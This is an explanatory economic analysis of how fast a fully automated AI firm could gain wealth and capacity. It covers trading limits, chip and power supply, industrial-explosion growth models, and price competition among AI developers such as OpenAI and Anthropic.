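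Shareholders usually expect a say in running the company as well as a share of its profits. Anthropic has given up less control than most companies do. Its seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues, and many of its business partners hold non-voting shares. An independent trust chooses most of the board. So Anthropic could issue billions of new shares, including to pay for acquisitions, without giving outside shareholders control. Investors accepted this because they expected the shares to rise. They might be warier of a company with no human managers, since there would be nobody to question about its plans or sue over false statements. Selling securities to the public also brings disclosure duties.

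### Could the firm trade its way to wealth?

A firm with millions of automated analysts might try to make money in financial markets. It would need no customers, factories or sales staff, and it could start within days. This could work very well for a small firm. But a firm's buying raises prices and its selling lowers them, so its profit per dollar shrinks as its positions grow.

Researchers who study trading costs often use a rule of thumb for the size of this effect:

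price movement ≈ typical daily price change × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Suppose a stock trades $1 billion a day and typically moves by 2% a day, and the firm's AI correctly predicts that it will rise 0.5%. Buying $28 million of the stock would push the price up by about 0.33%. If the firm pays that much extra on the whole order, it keeps the remaining 0.17%, or about $46,000, which is the most it can make from this prediction. An order twice as large would earn only about $16,000, and one above $62.5 million would lose money.

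If the AI correctly predicted a 1% rise instead, the most profitable order would be four times as large and earn eight times as much. A firm with much better AI than anyone else could therefore earn far more than today's funds do. But its trades would correct the mispricing it profits from, and other traders would copy what they could detect.

The record of the most successful trading fund suggests that very high returns become hard to sustain at around $10 billion. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned about 66% a year before fees over three decades. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Renaissance instead kept the fund at around $10 billion, closed it to outsiders and paid out the profits, presumably because it could not earn nearly as much on a larger sum. A fund of that size with that return makes about $6.6 billion a year. Ten times that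 amount would still fall slightly short of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic's commitments require over the next year.

Long-term investment allows larger positions. A firm that knew before others how much compute its next models would need could spend months buying shares in chipmakers and power companies. Nvidia alone was worth $3.6 trillion in November 2026, so the firm could build a position of tens of billions of dollars. But any gain might take years to arrive, and in the meantime the firm could not spend that money on its own chips. Securities law may also forbid such purchases if they rely on confidential information from a supplier or partner, and an AI developer's best information about chip demand would often be of that kind.

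## How fast could chips, power, factories and robots be added?

A firm with plenty of money still has to find chips, electricity and machines to buy, and suppliers can't make these nearly as fast as the firm can copy its AI workers. If it owns factories, it also needs buildings, materials, and either people or robots to do the physical work.

### From chips to workers

The estimate of 7 million AI workers for OpenAI in October 2025 implies roughly 15 workers per H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s.

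OpenAI has many more chips now. It had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its compute that year ran models for users, and the rest went to research and training. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its computing power also triples, it will end 2026 with the equivalent of 5.2 million H100s:

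5.2 million × ½ × 15 ≈ 39 million AI workers

That is about 1% of the world's workforce. OpenAI could double the number by giving up research and training, but then its AI would stop improving. Scaling up Epoch AI's original confidence interval in the same way gives a range of about 2 million to 1.7 billion workers.

Much of the uncertainty is about how much computing a job takes. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimates that the world's AI revenue in early 2026 paid for only 6.8 million AI workers. It assumes that a worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, about 12 times as many as a person would at the thinking speed Epoch AI used. It also counts only work that customers paid for, though the chips could have done more. Another method divides the speed of the chips by the speed of the human brain, which is perhaps 10¹⁵ operations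 a second. By that method, OpenAI's chips could have run only about 100,000 workers in 2025.

The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At 15 AI workers per H100, those chips could have run 300 million workers if they did nothing else. A firm that controlled every AI chip on Earth would therefore have had fewer workers than the human economy, though its workers would not have needed sleep or training.

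### The chip supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Part of this growth comes from better chips. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those chips doubled. Newer chips also move data through memory faster, which matters a lot for running AI agents. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A fully automated firm could assign millions of AI engineers to chip design, which might well speed up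 this progress.

Making more chips is slower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that output grows only as fast as the slowest step in a long supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon.

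*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chip production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new compute. A new chip plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Customers have booked TSMC's most advanced production line through 2028, as well as all of a planned Arizona plant on which construction had not started. TSMC has delayed maintenance to get more out of its existing machines.

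The shortage had not ended by late 2026. TSMC's chief executive said in June that demand had outstripped supply (Wang (2026), *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*), and it still did in September (Chen (2026), *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In December Broadcom was short of optical parts and circuit boards as well as silicon, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. TSMC plans to double its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028 (AsiaAI.FYI (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*).

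Chipmakers could have built more plants earlier, but they feared being left with empty ones. Memory makers have gone bankrupt in past busts, and TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity later on. A rich firm could overcome some of this caution by paying for new plants in advance, but it would still have to wait for them to be built.

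### Data centers and power

Data centers can be built faster than chip plants. A large one typically takes one to three years, but a developer in a hurry can build faster. The Colossus 1 site in Tennessee grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to 200,000 in under six months. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

By mid-2026 the record holder was a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, it had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, drew about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100. At this price, a firm with 5.2 million H100s would have to spend about $260 billion to double its workforce, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its public offering.

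Power takes longer to add. A developer can build a solar farm or gas plant in one to three years, but may wait longer than that for equipment, permits and a grid connection. A nuclear plant usually takes more than five years. Even so, OpenAI's power capacity has roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Developers could add power this fast because the starting amount was so small. The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts in total, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

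If OpenAI's capacity tripled again in 2026, it would reach 5.7 gigawatts. Five more doublings would bring it to about 180 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of all American generating capacity. More efficient chips would somewhat reduce the power needed, since computing per watt improves by about 40% a year.

Whole economies have always added power and machines far more slowly than AI developers have. The last two rows of this table use historical figures from *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer's forum post.

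| What grew | Pace | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data center, since August 2024 | | 7 months |
| OpenAI's power capacity, 2023 to 2025 | about 3-fold a year | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| China's electricity production, 2004 to 2007 | 14.2% a year | 5.2 years |
| South Korea's physical capital, at its fastest | 13.2% a year | 5.6 years |

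The engineer doubts that these historical rates are an upper limit. Complex machines are expensive largely because they and their parts take a lot of skilled labor to make. An MRI scanner, for example, needs a superconducting magnet that specialists make in small numbers with equipment that is hard to build. If AI made skilled labor nearly free, such machines might become much cheaper and quicker to produce.

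### How fast can machines make machines?

Economists can estimate a limit for production as a whole with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It uses tables of what every industry buys from every other. For example, a steelmaker buys ore and electricity, the power company buys turbines, and the turbine maker buys steel. In 1945, Leontief used such tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

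The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum growth rate of such an economy. A made-up example has two industries and needs no workers. Each machine in the machine factory uses 10 tons of steel to make one new machine a year, and each machine in the steel mill makes 10 tons of steel a year. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

Suppose the economy has 100 machines. If 50 work in the mill and 50 in the factory, the mill makes 500 tons of steel a year, just enough for 50 new machines. After 10 old ones wear out, 140 are left, so the economy grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. This even split gives the fastest growth. With 80 machines in the factory and 20 in the mill, there is only enough steel for 20 new machines, and the economy grows by 10% a year.

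With hundreds of industries the calculation has the same form. In a growing economy, each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, what wears out, and what goes into expansion:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists every industry's output, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the stock of equipment needed. Von Neumann's maximum is the value of g at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation with nothing left for consumption. In the example, g is 0.4 and the mix is 10 tons of steel for every machine.

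### Binder's estimate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applied this method to US government tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months.

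Today's economy grows much more slowly because building more factories is of little use without more workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that wear out. If an economy could manufacture workers, people would have a reason to reinvest far more of its output.

The robots would be a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a humanoid robot, which has many of the same parts as a car, costs $30,000. If it worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. His technical account, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, also tests a case in which robots and computing cost ten times as much. In that case, the economy doubles in just over two years, even if factories keep their present hours.

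How intensively factories run matters more. With moderate delays and more expensive mining, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if factories run as they would in a national emergency, and in nine months if they run continuously. The delays average a month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

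Raw materials would slow growth less than one might expect, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% to 0.5% in a century, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because building up four times today's capital would use up most of what remains. At today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

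These results concern physical output, and Binder does not convert them into money. If machines become plentiful, their prices will fall, so a firm's stock of machines could double while its revenue hardly changes.

The calculation may be weakest on chips. In the discussion below the technical account, one reader doubted that anyone could double production of the most advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long building times by building more plants at once. That is possible in principle, but if a plant takes three years to build and output is to double every year, the plants under construction must have seven times the capacity of those in operation. The chip industry is building far less than that, and its present shortage comes partly from having invested too little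 in 2023 and 2024. Binder acknowledged that broad industry categories could hide such a bottleneck.

### A slow start

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and houses and too few machine tools. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest way to move from today's mix to the right one without letting people's consumption fall. He tracks electricity and other utilities because every industry needs them and they are slow to expand. The table shows how many years after full automation utility output would reach each multiple of today's level.

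| Case | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Factories run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Around the clock, half-year delays, half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 | |

A first doubling in about four years seems reasonable on his assumptions, and the second takes about two more. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes so little of them compared with what fast growth would require. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

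Doubling every four years means growing about 19% a year, not far above China's 14% in the mid-2000s. The later doublings would have no precedent. In the first years, prices of physical goods would probably rise, since investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might work in factories for a while.

Some of Binder's assumptions are generous. For example, his model has a planner who always invests in the right industries, which no real economy has. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables show what machines could do if AI could run them all, but not when AI will be able to do so or whether governments would allow it.

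In other ways the assumptions are cautious, because technology would likely improve. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes another piece of Binder's work, a design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labor could build. If the design worked, electricity might not be the slowest industry to grow.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

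Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how physical production might accelerate in three stages. They call it a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and get advice from an AI that watches every movement, while other AIs plan the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make workers twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as office workers lose their jobs and take up manual work. Multiplying these factors and rounding gives about ten times as much physical output.

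A tenfold gain seems too high early on. If bricklayers work twice as fast, they need twice as many bricks, and doubling the number of factory workers requires more machines. The best firms also do better partly because they have better equipment, which AI advice can't quickly replicate. But a firm with fully automated cognitive labor could start this stage sooner than the others because it needs no robots.

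In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and make more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. Small machines could copy themselves faster than large ones, much as bacteria multiply faster than animals.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital. If all of that added value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, which would bring the doubling time down to a year or less.

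Their second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as well would earn $240,000, so one that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that $100,000 includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes the robot, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double every year, new factories must pay for themselves much sooner. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

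These results agree with Binder's, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. If costs fall as they have in the economy as a whole, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots. Starting from one doubling a year, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. The total stays under six years however many doublings there are, so the pattern must eventually end. They suggest a limit of days or weeks per doubling, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about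 six weeks. Animals show that self-copying this fast is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build factories that can do it.

### Will physical work stay hard to automate?

All of this requires robots that can do nearly everything human hands do. Binder argues that hardware has not been the main obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated on patients by remote control. If AI can do every job people do at a computer, he expects it can control such machines too.

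Bara takes the opposite view, based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and picking things up, are hard for machines. In his numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92.

The 92-year estimate depends on a very low starting point. Bara assumes that all the world's AI chips perform 10²² operations a year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's alone perform about 10²⁵ a day. Starting from the world's actual computing power of about 10²⁹ operations a year, his formula gives about ten years. But his example has only 500,000 workers. With a billion workers and the higher starting point, automating physical work would take almost 50 years if computing power grew 22% a year, as he assumes,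 or about ten years if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

So the example doesn't show that automation will take decades, but the paradox is a good reason for caution. Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical work to be automated later, because records of it are scarce and expensive to gather. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much simpler tasks than repairing a steel mill.

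A few tasks that only people can do would not stop growth at first. Binder points out that if people are needed for one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. But the people who used to do the other 19 tasks would have to retrain, and a steelworker can't become an electrician in a week. If most physical work stayed hard for decades, a firm with fully automated cognitive labor would have to hire people to build and run its factories. Its physical capital would grow about as fast as it could find and train them.

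### From a whole economy to one firm

Binder's growth rates are for an economy that must make everything it needs. A single firm can buy from others, so it can grow faster than the economy while it is small. In the two-industry example, suppose there are 10,000 machines and the factories make 5,000 new ones a year. A firm with ten machines could double its stock in a week by buying about a tenth of that week's output, but a firm with 6,000 could not double in a year even if it bought every new machine.

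The world invests about $30 trillion a year and has physical capital worth perhaps $420 trillion. To double its capital in a year, a firm with $1 trillion would have to buy about 3% of the new capital the world builds that year, and a firm with $10 trillion would have to buy a third. A firm with more than $30 trillion, or about 7% of the world's capital, could double in a year only if it bought existing assets or total investment rose.

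Rising prices would slow the firm well before that. Suppose it buys 1% of an industry's output and wants to double its purchases. If each 1% rise in price leads suppliers to produce only 0.5% more, and no other customer cuts back, the price rises by about 2%. If the firm already buys 20% of the output, doubling its purchases raises the price by 44%, so it spends almost three times as much to get twice the goods. In practice, some other customers would buy less and leave more for the firm, but only because the price had risen.

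This has already happened in AI's supply chain. AI companies bought a growing share of the world's memory chips, and the price of some kinds rose by more than 600% in 2025. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen 2026) reports that makers of older chips have raised their prices too. According to CNAS, AI companies long got more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they are now reaching the limit of TSMC's total capacity on some production lines. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processors.

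Suppliers don't always sell to the highest bidder. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and it reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when they pay less. A supplier that fears an AI bust may prefer a slower-growing customer it trusts.

AI developers can still increase their computing power faster than the world's total for a while by taking a larger share of the chip supply. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 9% of the world's AI computing power, and the five leading developers together used about 30%. If all five quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it before the end of 2028. A single firm could go on longer, but only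 by taking chips from the others. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, which companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year to expand.

A firm could escape some of these limits by making its own inputs. Part 2 of Binder's technical account includes a simple model in which investors put money into a self-sufficient robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of American output each year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%, or around $30 billion a year. A large company could afford that, so the model might seem to imply that a single firm could build a second American economy.

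But the model allows the robot economy to grow at the maximum rate from the first dollar. In reality, $30 billion pays for about one advanced chip plant, with nothing left for the mines, steel mills and power stations that a self-sufficient economy also needs. Until the firm had all of these, it would have to buy most of its inputs from slower-growing companies.

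## What happens when competitors have similar AI?

A firm that buys its chips and machines from others can buy only as many as it can fund from profits and investors, and its profits depend on what its rivals charge. Suppose a job costs $100 when people do it and $1 when the firm's AI does it. If nobody else has such AI, the firm can charge almost $100. If a rival's AI can do it at a cost of $2, the firm has to charge about $2 to keep its customers. If the rival's cost is also $1, the two firms undercut each other until the price is about $1 and neither makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

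The firm's own cost is $1 in all three cases. Its profit depends on the gap between its cost and the next-best supplier's, so cheaper AI doesn't raise its profit if the rival's AI gets cheaper too. If both companies' costs fell to ten cents, they would still make no profit.

The table applies these prices to the roughly $27 trillion a year that the world spends on cognitive labor. It assumes a price elasticity of demand of one, so customers spend the same total at any price.

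| Next-best supplier | Price of the job | Yearly sales | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at $100 | almost $100 | $27 trillion | $26.7 trillion |
| A rival's AI, at $2 | about $2 | $27 trillion | $13.5 trillion |
| A rival's AI, at $1 | about $1 | $27 trillion, shared | none |

Rivals also differ in quality. Suppose customers value the firm's work at $100 and the rival's at $60, and the rival charges $2. A customer who picks the rival gains $58, so the firm can charge up to $42. If the work were equally good, the firm could charge only $2, so a lead in ability can be worth much more than a lead in cost.

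### How far apart are the leading developers?

The leading developers have similar capabilities, at least in the models they sell. On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Eight points on this index corresponded to about four months of progress at the time, so the four-point gap between first and last was roughly two months. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

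The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was no wider in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, judged Astra to be about as good as Fable 5.1. Many companies buy from both developers and move work between them when a new release changes which model is best for a task, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra.

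Benchmarks may understate the gap that customers care about, as Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own office work suggests. Developers may also have better models that they don't sell.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so any company with suitable chips can run it and sell access. Many sellers then offer the same product, and the price tends toward the cost of running it. A developer that keeps its weights private can charge more only if its model is better or cheaper to run than the best open one.

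Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of research on the subject, put the lag at around three months in October 2025. It also lists longer lags on two specialized tests, one of cyberattack and defense skills and one of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that the lag depends on whether the test questions are public.

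| Test | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to ordinary work, because developers can tune their models to public questions. The newsletter Interconnects, drawing on experience using the models, similarly describes open models as surprisingly strong on many benchmarks but less robust in practice, where, for example, users have to restart them more often during long tasks.

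Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, performs close to the leading closed models. Of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot had an interest in choosing tests that its model did well on. But the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 performed about equally well at a similar cost per task, according to *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

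### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, in which the follower sends the leader's stronger model many tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Because the follower starts with finished examples, it doesn't have to repeat the expensive trial and error the leader needed to find out how to get good answers.

The examples can be very cheap. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost a follower $500,000 at $50 per million tokens. By comparison, OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research in the first quarter of 2026.

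Followers seem to need less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Distillation may explain some of the difference, but training methods also improved in those months, so we can't tell from this comparison how much distillation explains.

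Distillation shortens a lead but doesn't remove it, because the follower has to wait until it can use the leader's model, then collect answers and train on them. The follower's model also learns only from the tasks the follower asks about, which may be one reason why open models do worse on unfamiliar tests. A leader can block accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests and can hide its model's reasoning, but it still has to show the answers to paying customers.

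### How fast prices fall

The price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly once several companies can supply it. Epoch AI examined six benchmarks with data up to early 2025 and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. At that rate, a job that first sold for $100 would sell for about $29 after four months and $2.50 after a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure they would continue.

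In September 2026, OpenAI undercut the price of its own new model within a month. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol, released on September 29, cost $2 and $10, and Woolf found it about as good as Astra. The price of rereading earlier parts of a conversation, which makes up most of the cost of coding agents, fell by 90%.

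These cuts were part of a price war. OpenAI had cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, as American developers competed with cheaper Chinese rivals for customers worried about their AI bills (Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026)). Even after the cut, Luna cost nearly twice as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of similar ability. In the month after mid-July, the prices customers paid for the main American models fell by almost a quarter, according to an index cited by 观察者网.

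Prices of the best models have been steadier. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that from 2020 to early 2026 the price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years. Prices of the best models showed no clear trend, mainly because models that reason at length before answering cost far more. Models in each class also improved, so these figures understate how fast the price of a fixed level of ability fell. They also predate the price war, which has since reached even top models such as Anthropic's Fable.

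A company can lower its prices without earning less profit per job if its costs also fall. Anthropic and OpenAI both said their September models were cheaper to run and that they were passing on the savings. A company without close rivals would have kept more of those savings. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, thinks the price war is making it harder for both companies to profit from AI (Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*).

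So far, price competition seems to have reduced revenue only slightly. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, although its largest cuts came only in September. OpenAI cut prices aggressively and still increased its revenue by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)). Some of that growth probably came from Anthropic's customers.

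### How much developers keep

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). It was 42% for 2025 as a whole (张, 2026, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*).

Anthropic's gross margin is harder to estimate. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated it at about 44% for the second quarter, before Anthropic published its accounts. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and, Kahn reports, spent $2.4 billion on compute for customers. Those figures would imply a margin of about 85%, but this ignores other costs of sales, such as the cut that cloud providers take.

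Either way, competition has not yet pushed prices down to the cost of serving customers. In the opening example, a firm with a cost of $1 and a rival with a cost of $2 has a gross margin of 50%. OpenAI's margin is therefore about what one would expect if it had a moderate lead over the next-best supplier.

But OpenAI has to pay for that lead. In the first quarter it had $2.2 billion left after covering the cost of serving customers, and it spent nearly four times that on research. Its adjusted losses grew again in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic did better. Its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second (Nolan). Either company could raise its profit for a few months by cutting research, but rivals would then catch up and its prices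 would fall.

### When compute is scarce

Bertrand's result assumes that each company can serve every customer who wants to buy. If the rival with a cost of $2 has only enough chips for a tenth of the market, the firm can still charge the other customers close to $100.

Another 19th-century French mathematician, Augustin Cournot, described companies that first decide how much to produce and then sell it at whatever price the market will bear. With n identical companies and a price elasticity of one,

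price = cost × n ÷ (n − 1)

If two companies compete, each would charge double its cost. With five, each would charge 25% more than cost, and with ten, 11% more. This model fits AI better than Bertrand's when developers have to order chips years ahead.

There is good evidence that compute is scarce. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI researchers found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. But scarcity also raises developers' costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute it had ordered years ahead (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Much of the benefit of scarcity therefore goes to whoever owns the chips. Long contracts signed early can protect a developer's profit, because a newcomer has to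 pay today's prices.

The price cuts of 2026 came during this shortage, which suggests that scarce compute does less to keep prices up than one might hope. Part of the reason is that more efficient models can do more work on the same chips.

### Data and switching costs

A developer with many customers can see where its AI fails and improve it. In Patel's automated firm, all copies would learn from each other's work, so the company with the most customers might improve fastest. But customers often don't want to share their data. Some objected to how Anthropic's Fable model retained their data, and 张 writes that Anthropic won contracts with banks and law firms partly by promising that its coding agent would leave customers' data alone. Customers can also use their data to build their own AI. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5.

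Private data would matter more in work with few public examples, such as running a chip plant. The manufacturer usually owns that data and could sell it to several AI developers or keep it.

Programmers can switch models easily. Woolf writes that they can try a new one on their own code by changing one setting. Among larger customers, DoorDash and Airbnb have started using Chinese models to control costs, and Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its AI spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

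On the other side, 张 argues that Microsoft and Google make it harder for customers to leave by selling AI together with their cloud services. Sacra reports that customers who were paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, but this is weak evidence of lock-in because the market is growing so fast. A fully automated firm that ran a customer's whole accounting department would be harder to replace than a chatbot. But a rival's AI could do most of the work of switching, and could run both systems side by side until the customer trusted the new one.

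### Keeping the best model

A firm could refuse to sell its best model and use it only to make products, such as drug or chip designs. Rivals couldn't distill a model they can't use, though they could still study the products.

Developers already hold some models back, for varying reasons. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, to approved customers in cybersecurity and life sciences. Google's AI co-mathematician was unreleased when Epoch AI listed it in spring 2026. Sacra cites reporting that Anthropic also has a team of 15 people designing chips with Claude's help, but nobody has published how much time Claude saves them.

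A firm that holds back its best model gives up revenue that could fund the next one, because customers will pay most for the best model. Holding the model back also protects profit only while rivals lack similar AI. Once a rival can design an equally good chip for $1, the price of chip designs falls just as the price of tokens would. A firm that makes products in many industries also turns its customers into competitors, as Anthropic found with Spellbook.

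### A lead that grows

The best hope of lasting profit may be a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesized period in which AI rapidly improves AI software without needing more chips. Suppose two developers are four months apart, and AI makes research five times as fast once it reaches a certain level. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has made progress that would have taken 20 months at the old pace. The gap between them on Epoch AI's index has grown from 8 points to 40.

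The follower is still only four months behind on the calendar, but that lead is now worth much more. Customers who might have settled for a slightly worse model would pay a great deal for one that was 20 months better. The gap would shrink again if the leader ran out of easy improvements or the follower could learn quickly from the leader's published work and outputs.

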